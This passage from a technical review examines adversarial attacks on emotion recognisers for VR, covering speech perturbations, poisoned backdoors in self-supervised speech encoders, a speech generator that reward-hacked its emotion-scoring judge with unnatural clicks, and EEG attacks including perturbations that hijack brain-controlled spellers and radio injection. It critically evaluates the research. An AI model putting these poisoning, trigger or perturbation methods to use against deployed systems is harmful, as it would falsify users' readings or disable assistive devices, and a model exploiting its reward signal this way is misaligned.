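A headset app with permission to record audio receives the sound of the user's voice, but for the face it receives only numbers, not images. Attacks on speech therefore need less adapting to VR than attacks on photographs. Their main weakness is that researchers usually alter the recording digitally, and many of these changes stop working when the recording is played aloud.

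### From sound wave to emotion label

A microphone records changes in air pressure as a long list of numbers, the waveform. Many emotion recognisers convert this list into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, used a typical conversion. They sampled speech 16,000 times a second and cut it into three-second clips, looping shorter pieces to fill the time. Their software divided each clip into slices of 368 samples (23 milliseconds), with a new slice starting every 184 samples. In the usual form of the calculation, a Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency k in slice m, and a weighted sum then groups the frequencies into bands:

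X(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(184m + n) · e^(−2πikn/368)

S(m, j) = log( Σₖ Mⱼₖ · |X(m, k)|² )

Here x is the waveform, n indexes the samples within a slice, and w fades the slice in and out. Mⱼₖ is the weight of frequency k in band j. The 128 bands follow the Mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low frequencies and wide ones for high. The result, S, is a log-Mel spectrogram. For a three-second clip, it has 128 × 261 = 33,408 values.

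The recogniser cuts this grid into nine strips, each a third of a second long. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of model often used for images, detects patterns in each strip. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, then combines the nine results, and a final layer gives each emotion a probability.

An attacker can change the spectrogram or the waveform. Changing the spectrogram is simpler, because FGSM and similar attacks can treat each of its values as a pixel. But a spectrogram has to be converted back into sound before it can be played. Taking |X|² discards the phase of each frequency (the point its wave has reached when the slice begins), so software has to estimate the phase during the conversion. The slices also overlap by half, so nearly every sample affects two neighbouring columns. If an attack changes one column but not the next, there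 may be no sound that would produce the altered spectrogram. The software then produces a sound that comes close, and the spectrogram the recogniser computes from it may lack the changes the attack depended on.

In *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection*, Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried FGSM and PGD on acoustic features. Both attacks fooled the recognisers on more than 90% of the clips while the data remained as features. After conversion back to audio, the speech was so garbled that transcription software got none of the attacked clips right. Changing the waveform directly avoids the conversion, because the result is already audio.

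### Early attacks

In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2017) altered the waveform directly and reported a large drop in accuracy with little damage to the sound. According to Facchinetti and colleagues, the attack used FGSM against two networks that sort raw audio into two emotional classes. With ε = 0.015, the error rate rose from 16% to 48% for one network and from 15% to 42.5% for the other. Perturbations made for the second network also transferred to the first.

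With two classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and an attack that reliably flipped the label would push the rate towards 100%. Facchinetti and colleagues incorrectly describe 50% as the upper limit. This attack made the recognisers nearly useless, but it did not give the attacker control over their outputs.

A year later, Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* that gradient-based attacks do not suit speech, because the step that extracts acoustic features has no convenient derivative. The objection is reasonable for a feature such as pitch, which software typically finds by searching for peaks. It does not apply to the log-Mel spectrogram, because every step in the formulas above is differentiable, so an attacker who knows the model can trace the gradient back to each sample of the waveform.

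Latif and colleagues instead added recordings of a café, a meeting and a station to the speech. They matched the added noise to the background noise already in each clip, then scaled it by a factor between 0.1 and 2. The recogniser sorted speech into positive and negative emotions. At a factor of 2, its error rate rose from 31.65% to 56.87% on the FAU-AIBO dataset and from 43.59% to 66.87% on IEMOCAP. On IEMOCAP, the recogniser was therefore not much better than guessing even before the attack. Five listeners could not tell 91% of the altered FAU-AIBO clips and 96% of the altered IEMOCAP clips from the originals.

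The exact size of the effect is uncertain because one table in the paper gives the highest error rate under café noise on FAU-AIBO as 56.87% and another gives it as 68.82%. The researchers did not tailor the noise to the model, so the experiment is closer to a test of how well a recogniser works in a noisy room. Someone using a headset with the television on might cause similar errors by accident.

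### Seven attacks on one type of recogniser

In a much broader comparison, Facchinetti and colleagues trained the same CNN-LSTM design separately on acted speech in German (the EmoDB dataset), Italian (EMOVO) and English (RAVDESS), with five emotions in each language. They then tried seven untargeted attacks on the spectrograms.

Five of the attacks were white-box: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), DeepFool and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD without the random start. DeepFool treats the boundary between two labels as straight, moves the input to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the label changes. JSMA finds the few input values that most influence the label and changes only those.

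The other two were black-box attacks. PixelAttack uses an evolutionary search to find a few values to alter, at most ten in the main results. BoundaryAttack starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original clip, checking that the label stays wrong. It needs only the model's predicted labels.

The table gives the percentage of test clips that each recogniser still labelled correctly.

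| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| FGSM | 10.9 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| DeepFool | 6.1 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| JSMA | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.9 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| PixelAttack | 54.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| BoundaryAttack | 4.5 | 7.6 | 20.4 |

For each attack, the researchers reported the most damaging setting, so these figures favour the attacker. Random guessing among five emotions would score about 20%. Every attack except PixelAttack reduced accuracy to that level or well below it. PixelAttack still lowered the recognisers' accuracy by between 36 and 59 percentage points by changing no more than ten of 33,408 values.

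But some of the perturbations were very large. The researchers rescaled the spectrograms so that a typical value lay about one unit from the average. DeepFool changed each value by 1.1 to 1.9 units on average, which is more than the normal variation in the data. FGSM needed an average change of 1.07 units for its best result in German, though only 0.20 in English. The Carlini-Wagner attack did similar damage with changes of 0.03 to 0.05 units. JSMA's average change was only 0.002 to 0.003 units. It changed values in steps of one unit, so it probably altered about 100 values or fewer in each clip.

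Facchinetti and colleagues found that listeners could usually identify the attacked audio because it was noticeably quieter, even though the attack changed less than 1% of the spectrogram's values. This may be because the attack adds a few very loud points and the audio software then turns everything else down to accommodate them. The accuracies in the table are for altered spectrograms, so they do not show how well the attacks would work if someone played the audio and the recogniser computed a new spectrogram from it.

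The high accuracy before the attacks probably also overstates how well a recogniser with this design would do on a new VR user. The researchers made eight extra copies of each recording by changing its speed or pitch. The German test set has 837 clips, but only 339 German recordings were left after the researchers removed two emotions, so the test set must include altered copies. Other copies of the same recordings were probably in the training data, and the same actors' voices could appear in both sets.

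The researchers removed anger, among other emotions, from all three datasets, partly to balance the number of examples. The results therefore do not show how easily an attacker could hide or fake anger, which a designer of an adaptive loop would probably want to detect.

The study found little difference between the three languages. Under the white-box attacks, average accuracy fell to between 6% and 7% in each. Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that English may be the most vulnerable and Italian the most resistant, but the datasets also differ in their actors, emotions and size, so the small differences may have nothing to do with language. The differences between male and female voices were also minor.

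An attacker could compute the perturbations quickly. The Basic Iterative Method took 51 seconds for the 1,791 English clips, or about 28 milliseconds each, on a single graphics card. However, the method requires the whole three-second clip before it can calculate the perturbation. Someone who controlled the audio stream could hold the clip back briefly and alter it, but someone in the same room would be too late because the user would already have finished speaking.

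### Noise played through the air

An attacker in the room needs a sound prepared in advance that works whatever the user says. Testa and colleagues built a privacy system, DARE-GP, that quietly plays such a sound when a user speaks to an Amazon Echo. It is meant to hide the user's emotion from Amazon while leaving the words clear enough for Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant. A 2026 patent application, *Privacy Against Acoustic Recognition of Emotion*, describes the system.

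The noise consists of three tones between 100 and 4,000 Hz, each lasting 2.5 to 4 seconds. The software starts with random sets of tones, mixes each set with recorded speech, and recombines the best sets over many rounds. It ranks them by multiplying two scores:

fitness = deception × transcription

The deception score rises as the tones lower the probability that a substitute recogniser assigns to the correct emotion, with a large bonus for each clip the recogniser gets wrong. The transcription score lies between 0 and 1 and drops to 0 if the tones cause a transcription error in any clip in the sample. Noise that drowned out the speech would therefore have a fitness of zero, even though it would fool the recogniser every time.

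The finished noise is a universal perturbation, and the software never queries the recogniser it targets. Testa and colleagues first mixed the noise with speech digitally and tested it on seven other recognisers. They excluded clips that a recogniser had misclassified without the noise, and counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser got the emotion wrong and the transcript was still correct. The success rate was between 67% and 85% on six recognisers, but only 30% on the seventh, which was built on a speech model called wav2vec.

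Playing the noise aloud adds further difficulties. If x is the speech and δ the noise, the microphone records roughly

y = h₁ ∗ x + h₂ ∗ δ + b

where b is background sound. The terms h₁ and h₂ describe how the room changes each sound on its way to the microphone, and ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed echoes. The attacker usually does not know h₂, which can smear a finely tuned perturbation until it no longer works. Long, steady tones are less fragile, because echoes can change a tone's loudness and phase but not its frequency. Testa and colleagues also placed the loudspeaker against the Echo, so that some of the vibration travelled through the casing and avoided the room altogether.

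In these tests, a loudspeaker played recorded speech to an Echo and a smaller Echo Dot. At one foot, 81% of clips on both devices fooled an emotion classifier while Alexa still transcribed them correctly. The rate was 74% on both devices at five feet, and 71% on the Dot at nine feet. In a separate test, a small computer listened for the word "Alexa" and started the noise about 0.15 seconds later. This automatic version succeeded 74% of the time. The loudest noise measured 50 decibels, in a room with a background level of 46.

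This is the only attack on emotion recognition in this section that researchers played through the air. The test still did not fully reflect real use. The speech came from two actresses, and the researchers downloaded the recordings from Amazon and scored them themselves, so they did not test any emotion software that Amazon might run. The noise also had to be tailored to the user, because noise designed on one set of speakers did not work on another.

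Testa and colleagues tested several ways for a company to remove the noise. Filtering out a narrow band around each tone, for instance, lowered the success rate by no more than about eight percentage points. They ruled out adversarial training because the company would not have the user's clean speech or know the user's true emotion. But the company needs neither, because it could retrain its recogniser on public, labelled recordings with random tones added, as with photo filters. The study did not test this countermeasure.

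A VR headset's microphones are close to the mouth, so the voice would be louder relative to outside noise. A malicious app could play tones through the headset's speakers, which share a casing with the microphones, but voice-chat software often subtracts the sound the device is playing.

DARE-GP is untargeted, so it offers little control over what the recogniser reports. When one of the seven recognisers misclassified speech, it labelled it angry or surprised more than 68% of the time. The noise can therefore cause a system to record a false emotion, as the photo filters in *Lie to Me* can. Testa and colleagues describe an earlier attack, AdvPulse, which plays half-second pulses of sound through the air and can target a specific answer. It works against systems that identify speakers or recognise commands, and it requires full knowledge of the model.

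### Changing the voice itself

Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, propose a simpler method, in which people hide their emotions by changing the pitch and tempo of a recording with an ordinary phone app. Some of these apps have had millions of downloads, so many people already know how to use the controls. The researchers consider opponents who use neural networks or a general model such as GPT-4o, which can analyse audio files, and who may try to reverse the edit. They report that the method hid emotion effectively on three datasets.

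Facchinetti and colleagues trained their recognisers on speech sped up or slowed down by up to 25% and shifted in pitch by up to three semitones. The recognisers scored around 90% on a test set that included such edited copies. That score is probably inflated, as explained above, but it suggests that moderate edits would not protect anyone for long against a company that trained its recogniser on edited speech. Larger edits might work better, but they would make the voice sound less natural.

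Tempo changes are also of little use in a live conversation. Software cannot speed up words the user has not yet spoken, and slowing speech makes the delay grow with every sentence. Pitch shifting works live, so it is the more practical option for voice chat in VR.

### A backdoor planted with synthetic speech

The wav2vec recogniser, which resisted DARE-GP best, belongs to a newer type built on a self-supervised encoder, a large network that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio, often by predicting hidden parts of it. A developer adds a small classifier and fine-tunes the whole model on a modest set of clips labelled with emotions. Because the encoder takes in the waveform, an attacker does not have to convert a spectrogram back into sound. An attacker could also target the fine-tuning data.

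Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, planted backdoors in four such encoders: wav2vec 2.0, WavLM, data2vec and UniSpeech-SAT. They made the trigger with text-to-speech software, which turns written words into a synthetic voice. The trigger g is a short snippet of neutral speech, a tenth as long as the average clip in the dataset. The attacker adds it to the waveform x from sample τ onwards:

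x̃(s) = x(s) + g(s − τ),  for τ ≤ s < τ + L

where s counts the samples and L is the length of the trigger. The researchers set τ at 80% of the way through each clip, so a three-second clip of average length would contain 0.3 seconds of synthetic speech, starting at 2.4 seconds. They then changed the clip's label to "angry" and put it back in the training set. During fine-tuning, the model learns that the snippet predicts anger whatever the rest of the clip sounds like. The attacker does not need access to the model or the training software. Later, adding the same snippet to a happy clip should make the model call it angry.

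Huang and colleagues tested this on datasets of Arabic, French, Mandarin and English speech. On clips without the trigger, average accuracy was 86.99% for clean models and 84.63% for poisoned ones. A developer could easily attribute that drop of 2.36 percentage points to chance. The drop was larger in some cases; for example, data2vec's accuracy on the English dataset fell from 77.1% to 67.6%.

The researchers report that, with the trigger present, the attack's average success rate was 96.3% for Arabic, 80.0% for French, 53.1% for Mandarin and 82.8% for English. The paper's table of results for each model gives different averages of 96.0%, 75.0%, 47.2% and 78.7%, respectively. The success rate also counts clips that were already angry. The Mandarin dataset has six emotions. If they are equally common and the angry clips keep their label, a success rate of 47.2% means the trigger changed the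 answer for only about 37% of the other clips.

All of these success rates come from models trained on data that was 60% poisoned. The abstract claims high success at "low poisoning ratios", but the reported figures do not support that. On the English dataset, the researchers had to poison about 40% of the data to exceed 80% success against wav2vec 2.0, about 50% against data2vec, and more against the other two models. WavLM was the most resistant. When the researchers poisoned all the data, success exceeded 90% for every model, but accuracy on ordinary clips fell to between 22% and 29%.

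Poisoning on that scale would be hard to hide from anyone who counted the labels. In a dataset with six equally common emotions, relabelling a random 60% of the clips as angry raises the share of angry clips from 17% to about 67%. The small loss of accuracy and the success rates also come from different sets of models, because the loss is averaged over all poisoning levels up to 60%, while the success rates apply only to the 60% level.

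In the study's example of wav2vec 2.0 on the French dataset, the trigger reduced accuracy, averaged over seven emotions, from 81.4% in the clean model to 2.0% in the poisoned one. If the backdoor had reliably produced the attacker's chosen label, "angry", nearly all of the angry clips would still have been labeled correctly, which alone would have kept the average at about 14%. The trigger clearly disrupted this model, but the example does not show that it reliably produced the chosen label.

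Huang and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but report no listening test. They also mixed it into the audio digitally, so it is unknown whether it would work through a loudspeaker. They cite earlier research on other speech tasks that suggests physical triggers are possible, including TrojanRoom, an attack in which the echo of a particular room activates the backdoor. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Fortier and colleagues of backdoors in language models that process speech showed that poisoning a pretrained encoder can pass the weakness on to several tasks built on it. A poisoned encoder may be a more realistic danger for a VR developer than a dataset with mostly false labels, because developers commonly download encoders that someone else has trained.

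### A speech generator that exploited its emotion model

An emotion recogniser can also be fooled without anyone intending it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, studied software that generates emotional speech. An earlier training method, DiffRO, improves such a generator by having an emotion recogniser score its output. The generator receives a higher reward R when the recogniser is more confident that it hears the requested emotion. The training software then adjusts the generator's parameters θ in the direction that raises the reward:

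∇θ R = (∂R/∂τ) · (∂τ/∂θ)

Here τ is the generated speech. The first factor shows how the reward changes when the speech changes, the same kind of information a white-box attacker uses. An attacker uses it to alter one clip, whereas DiffRO uses it to alter the generator, so any weakness in the recogniser can affect everything the generator produces.

Wang and colleagues observed that the generator began to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t". The recogniser gave higher scores to speech with these sounds, although they made the speech worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

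The main evidence is ratings from 20 Mandarin speakers, who scored the speech from 1 to 5. Speech from the DiffRO generator scored 3.65 for emotion and 3.61 for naturalness. Speech from a generator trained on the same emotional recordings without a reward scored 3.52 and 3.72. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but the difference in naturalness is small and the margins of error overlap (±0.13 and ±0.07). The listeners also found the DiffRO speech somewhat more emotional, so the generator had not simply replaced emotion with clicks. The paper does not report the reward scores, which would have shown how much the clicks raised the recogniser's score.

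The researchers' own method, RRPO, retrains the recogniser before using it as a judge. It softens the training labels to make the recogniser less confident, mixes pieces of different clips together, and adds adversarial training on the recogniser's internal representation of speech. With this recogniser as the judge, the generator scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. The recogniser also became more accurate on three other datasets, with the largest gain, from 64.4% to 81.7%, on a Mandarin one. The adversarial training contributed little to that improvement, raising accuracy by about two percentage points on one dataset and lowering it slightly on the other two. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on unfamiliar speech as a sign that the recogniser is harder to exploit, but they did not test this by attacking it directly.

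## Attacks on readings of brain, heart and skin signals

Some researchers prefer to read emotion from the brain, heart and sweat glands because these signals seem harder to control than facial expressions or the voice, but that doesn't protect the readings from tampering by someone else. Nearly all published attacks in this area target EEG, and most alter stored recordings.

### What the sensors record

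EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages on the order of millionths of a volt. Researchers usually separate these signals into delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma frequency bands, from slowest to fastest. Some heart sensors record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG) through electrodes on the chest. Others shine light into the skin, often at the wrist, and follow the pulse of blood. A skin-conductance sensor passes a very small current between two electrodes and measures how easily it flows.

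Most of the attacks on EEG emotion recognisers use a dataset called SEED, for which 15 people watched 15 film clips meant to make them happy, sad or neutral while 62 electrodes recorded their brain activity (Sartipi and Cetin, 2024, *Robust EEG-based Emotion Recognition Using an Inception and Two-sided Perturbation Model*). Each recording is labelled with the emotion the clip was supposed to produce, which may differ from what the viewer felt. Another common dataset, DEAP, contains 1,280 recordings from 32 people who each watched 40 music videos (Zhang, Umar and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Data Poison Attacks on Human Emotion Evaluation Systems*).

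### The claim that nobody can fake a brainwave

Zhang and colleagues favour EEG for spotting employees who might harm their company because, they write, it is "impossible for people to conceal or influence their brainwaves". But they also note that alpha waves appear when a person relaxes with closed eyes and recede when the eyes open, so anyone can influence their alpha waves by shutting their eyes.

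Brain-controlled devices depend on this kind of influence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes wheelchairs that users steer by imagining moving a hand, which changes the activity on the opposite side of the brain. It also describes relaxation training in which people watch their own skin conductance and learn to alter it. Heart rate is easier still to change, since standing up raises it. Imitating the EEG of a particular emotion on demand is probably much harder, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the paper.

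The claim also doesn't cover people who tamper with the data, which the same researchers went on to do. They took recordings from 17 people wearing a five-electrode headset and changed some of the labels in the training set. The four labels are levels of risk (low, normal, medium and high), although the paper refers to emotions. In one version of the attack, every changed label became "high"; in the other, each moved up one level, and "high" became "low". The researchers poisoned 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data and report that the attack damaged all six types of model they tried, some less than others. The 75% condition is not very informative, because if three quarters of the labels follow the wrong rule, a model that learns its data perfectly will learn that rule.

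Researchers who study EEG as a kind of password have tested forgery more directly. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, wrote software that alters a stolen recording until an identity check accepts it as someone else's, using only the check's decision to accept or reject each attempt. Its success depended heavily on what people had been doing during the recording. When they had been resting, the checks distinguished people so poorly that an attacker might do best to submit another person's recording unaltered.

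Tapal and Bagley start from real recordings because nobody can yet generate convincing EEG of a specific person from scratch. But an attacker who wants a false emotion reading only has to change the genuine signal that the user supplies.

### The timing problem

Changing a signal that is still arriving is difficult because FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation from the complete input, and by the time a one-second stretch of EEG is complete, the recogniser already has it. Wu acknowledges in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* that his group's earlier attacks had this flaw and could not run live. As with speech, an attacker who controls the data stream could get round this by delaying it slightly, but an attacker at the electrodes could not. Meng et al. (2023) note that the attacker must also craft a different perturbation for every electrode and recording,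 and know exactly when each recording starts.

An attacker can compute a universal perturbation from old recordings and add it to new EEG as the data arrive, without seeing the new recording first. The best demonstration is *Tiny noise, big mistakes* by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), an attack on brain-controlled spellers rather than emotion recognition. These spellers let people with severe paralysis type by looking at letters on a screen.

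The first speller in the study shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns one at a time. About a quarter to half a second after a flash of the row or column containing the user's chosen character, the brain produces a small rise in voltage called a P300. A classifier checks for a P300 after every flash, and the speller types the character where the row and column it identifies cross. Each row and column flashes 15 times to improve reliability, so typing one character takes about half a minute.

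The attackers wanted a single perturbation that would make the classifier see a P300 after any flash. They collected recordings xᵢ that followed flashes the user was ignoring. In the notation used earlier for FGSM, their calculation amounts to

p = Σᵢ gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖,  where gᵢ = ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵢ, "no P300")

Changing recording i in the direction gᵢ lowers the classifier's confidence that the recording contains no P300. Dividing each gᵢ by its length gives every recording equal weight in the sum, p, which the attackers then scale to a small size. To make the speller type Z, they add p to the user's EEG just after the row and the column containing Z flash.

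The study tested the attack on stored recordings from two people. With 15 flashes, the speller typed the attackers' character 95.0% of the time for one person and 90.7% for the other, averaged over all 36 characters. It typed the user's character only 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% before the attack. With five flashes, the attackers succeeded 82.5% and 71.3% of the time. The perturbation had less than 1% of the EEG's power, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Wu reports that on a second dataset, the attack made the speller almost useless for four of eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis.

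In the second speller, every character flickers at its own rate. Looking at a character produces brain signals at the same rate, which software uses to identify the character. The attackers added a faint wave at the rate of the character they wanted. They tested the attack on the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. Its average success rate was at least 75% for six of them, but only 58% and 17% for the other two.

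Both attacks needed some EEG recorded earlier from the targeted person. The attacker had to time the P300 perturbation precisely, because it stopped working if it arrived even slightly late, whereas the flicker perturbation still worked fairly well when delayed.

An emotion recogniser gives the attacker no flashes to aim at, so it is closer to the second speller. Many EEG emotion recognisers work from the strength of each frequency band. Sartipi and Cetin, for example, compute a number called differential entropy for every electrode and band once a second. For a signal whose values follow a bell curve, it is

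h = ½ ln(2πe σ²)

where σ² is the signal's power in that band. If an attacker adds an unrelated wave of power v, the powers add and h rises by ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), whenever the wave begins. Suppose the wave has 0.3% of the EEG's total power. Placed in a band that holds half of that total, it raises h by only 0.003. In a weak band that holds 1% of the total, it raises h by 0.13. (Doubling the power in a band would raise h by 0.35.) A small, steady wave in a weak band could therefore have a noticeable effect without any timing at all. Lowering h is much harder, because the attacker would have to cancel a brain rhythm and so would need to know it in advance. This reasoning follows from the formula, and none of the studies in this section tested it on emotion.

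### Perturbations against emotion models

The earliest attacks on EEG models for tasks similar to emotion recognition targeted drowsiness estimation. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) describes a white-box attack that shifts a model's estimate of a driver's drowsiness by at least a fixed amount. Arousal is also measured on a continuous scale, so a similar method would probably work on arousal estimates.

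When they published in 2024, Sartipi and Cetin knew of no earlier study of how well EEG emotion recognition withstands perturbations. They trained a network on the SEED dataset to classify three emotions and tested it on people whose data was not used in training. A ten-step white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy from 86% to 55%, where guessing would score 33%. The attack changed the differential-entropy values computed from the EEG, not the recorded voltages.

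The 55% figure may understate the damage a determined attacker could do. Each PGD step was larger than the total change the attack was allowed to make, so the attack could not approach the best perturbation gradually. The paper also breaks down the results of a 20-step attack by emotion. Accuracy in that breakdown averages about 65%, although twice as many steps should do at least as much damage. The network misread a third of the sad recordings as neutral and 40% of the neutral ones as happy, but it never mistook sad for happy. Causing that error would have required a targeted attack, which the study did not try.

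An attacker will rarely know a recogniser's parameters but may know the public encoder it was built from. Researchers now release large EEG encoders, like the speech encoders discussed earlier, and a developer can download one, train it further on private emotion data and keep the resulting model secret. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked whether access to the public encoder is enough to attack the private model. Only one of their three tasks is emotion recognition, for which they used the SEED dataset. The others are recognising imagined movements and detecting seizures.

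The attacker in this study never queries the private model. They need the public encoder and a few labelled recordings, 20 for each emotion in the main tests. The encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the attack rescales these so that directions in which recordings of the same emotion vary widely count for less. Because 60 recordings are too few to measure that variation well, the method pulls each estimate partway towards the average. It then averages the recordings of each emotion c to get a typical example, the prototype p_c. For a new recording x with correct label y, it computes

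s_c(x) = cos( z(x), p_c )

L(x, y) = −ln( e^(s_y(x)) / Σ_c e^(s_c(x)) )

Here z(x) is the rescaled output of the encoder for x, and s_c measures how closely its direction matches the prototype's. The loss L is low when x resembles the prototype for its own emotion more than the others. One FGSM step through the encoder raises L as far as the limit allows. The step moves every voltage reading by a tenth of its channel's standard deviation, so the perturbation has about 1% of the signal's power, slightly more than in the attack on the P300 speller.

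The table gives the results for emotion only, as balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracies for the three emotions. "New person" means that the private model was trained on no data from the person tested.

| Encoder | What the developer trained | New person: before | New person: after | Familiar person: before | Familiar person: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | Final layer only | 53.9 | 33.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
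| Neuro-GPT | Final layer only | 46.0 | 23.8 | 50.1 | 27.4 |
| CBraMod | Final layer only | 51.7 | 36.0 | 74.7 | 24.9 |
| LaBraM | Whole model | 55.4 | 47.7 | 86.0 | 44.9 |
| Neuro-GPT | Whole model | 53.4 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 64.1 |
| CBraMod | Whole model | 52.7 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |

When the developer trained only the final layer, the attack reduced accuracy to about chance or below. This makes sense because the private model still contains the public encoder unchanged. Training the whole model alters the encoder and weakens the attack. For an app sold to strangers, the most realistic case is probably a fully trained model and a new person, where the attack lowered accuracy by only five to eight percentage points. However, those models were not very accurate even without the attack.

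Random noise alone could account for part of the damage, since it reduced the fully trained LaBraM model's accuracy for a familiar person from 86.0% to 71.2%. The attacker's labelled recordings also came from SEED itself, which favours the attacker. When Cong and colleagues took the recordings from a different dataset, accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on average, but they tested this only for imagined movement.

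The attack is untargeted and digital. It computes a new perturbation for every second of EEG, so the timing problem applies here too. It also uses the correct emotion label, so during a live session the attacker would have to guess what the user was feeling before falsifying the reading.

Researchers also use SEED for purposes other than emotion recognition, so attacks on emotion recognition are easy to overcount. *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024), for example, perturbs SEED recordings to fool models that identify people by their brainwaves.

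### Backdoors that keep the right labels

The first EEG backdoors worked like the speech backdoor described earlier, including the false labels, but used a brief, regular electrical pulse as the trigger. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses this pulse because it is easy to generate and works even if the attacker doesn't know when a recording starts. However, the pulse leaves an obvious mark on the frequency spectrum.

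A subtler backdoor, tested on SEED as well as on imagined movement and epilepsy, comes from Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*. Their attacker supplies part of the training data and has no control over the training. The attacker picks one real recording for each emotion to serve as its trigger. To poison a happy example, they blend in some of the frequencies of the happy trigger and leave the label alone:

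A′ = (1 − α) A + α A_trigger

A is the strength of a given frequency at a given electrode in the original example, A_trigger is the corresponding strength in the trigger, and α sets how much of the trigger to mix in. The attack blends only the electrodes and frequencies that a reinforcement-learning program selects by trial and error. The program's reward is higher when the poisoned model stays accurate on ordinary recordings and responds to the trigger as intended. The reward also increases when the changes use high frequencies, where people expect noise, and when they are spread out so that a filter cannot remove them all.

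After training, the attacker can blend the happy trigger into a sad recording to make the model label it "happy", or use a different trigger to get a different label. Liu and colleagues report that the attack worked on all three tasks and got past existing backdoor defences.

The poisoned data is harder to find because its labels are correct. A developer could notice the speech backdoor from its large surplus of "angry" clips, but counting or rechecking the labels here would reveal nothing wrong. The attack is harder to use live, because the blending depends on the strengths of the frequencies in the user's own EEG, which the attacker cannot measure until the segment is complete. A high-frequency trigger may also work poorly in a headset, because muscles in the face and scalp produce strong electrical signals at those frequencies, which could drown out the trigger whenever the wearer frowned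 or clenched their teeth.

### False brainwaves by radio

All the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can reach the data. Sensor injection instead introduces false signals through the sensor's wires. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, sent radio waves at an EEG cap and made its electronics record false brain signals.

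EEG equipment ignores radio frequencies, which are millions of times higher than brain rhythms. The attacker gets round this by sending a radio wave whose strength rises and falls in the pattern of the false brainwave, a(t), just as an AM station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. The cables and electrodes act as an antenna, so a voltage v = (1 + a(t)) cos ωt reaches the amplifier. A perfect amplifier would only make this voltage larger, and filters would then remove it. Real amplifiers also produce a small output proportional to v², and squaring the wave gives

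v² = ( ½ + a(t) + ½ a(t)² ) · ( 1 + cos 2ωt )

The cosine term is still at a radio frequency, so the filters remove it. The first bracket, multiplied by 1, changes slowly and contains a(t), which the equipment now records on top of the real EEG. The bracket also contains a(t)², which distorts the false signal. The researchers noticed such distortion in the form of extra frequencies alongside the wave they had sent.

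For safety, the researchers attached the electrodes to a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. The antenna stood 1.04 metres away. They then scaled the recorded interference to match the amplitude of the EEG recordings in a public dataset, added it to those recordings, and tested six models that detect epileptic seizures on the result. They did not test emotion recognition, which the paper mentions only as a use of EEG.

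Before the attack, the models classified 97% to 99% of the recordings correctly. When the researchers injected a simple sine wave, a neural network's accuracy fell to 37% and a decision tree's to 88%. Random noise confined to the theta band (4 to 7 cycles a second) reduced accuracy more overall. Accuracy fell to 20% for the neural network and one other model because they classified every recording as a seizure, and only 20% of the recordings contained one. This noise is difficult to filter out because a filter would also remove the genuine theta waves.

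These results show that the interference gets into the equipment and that, at a certain strength, it confuses the models. They don't show that an attack on a person would reach that strength, because the researchers set the strength themselves when they scaled the recordings. Nearly all the errors were normal readings classified as seizures, so the attacker disrupted the models but had little control over the outcome.

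A second study came much closer to producing a false emotion reading. Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, used the same principle on three EEG devices, including the Muse, a consumer headband. They forced a speller to type characters the researchers chose, crashed a thought-controlled drone, and made a meditation program report false meditative states. Such a program tells users how calm they seem, so it is already a simple adaptive loop. A meditative state belongs near the calm end of the arousal scale, though it isn't an emotion in Ekman's sense.

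Injected noise needs no timing to add power to a band, and differential entropy rises with power, so emotion recognisers might be vulnerable to it. A VR headset would be a different target from a cap with long cables, because electrodes built into a face cushion have short leads, which may pick up less interference, and the wearer keeps turning and moving. No study in this section injected signals into EEG sensors on a VR headset.

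### Heart and skin signals

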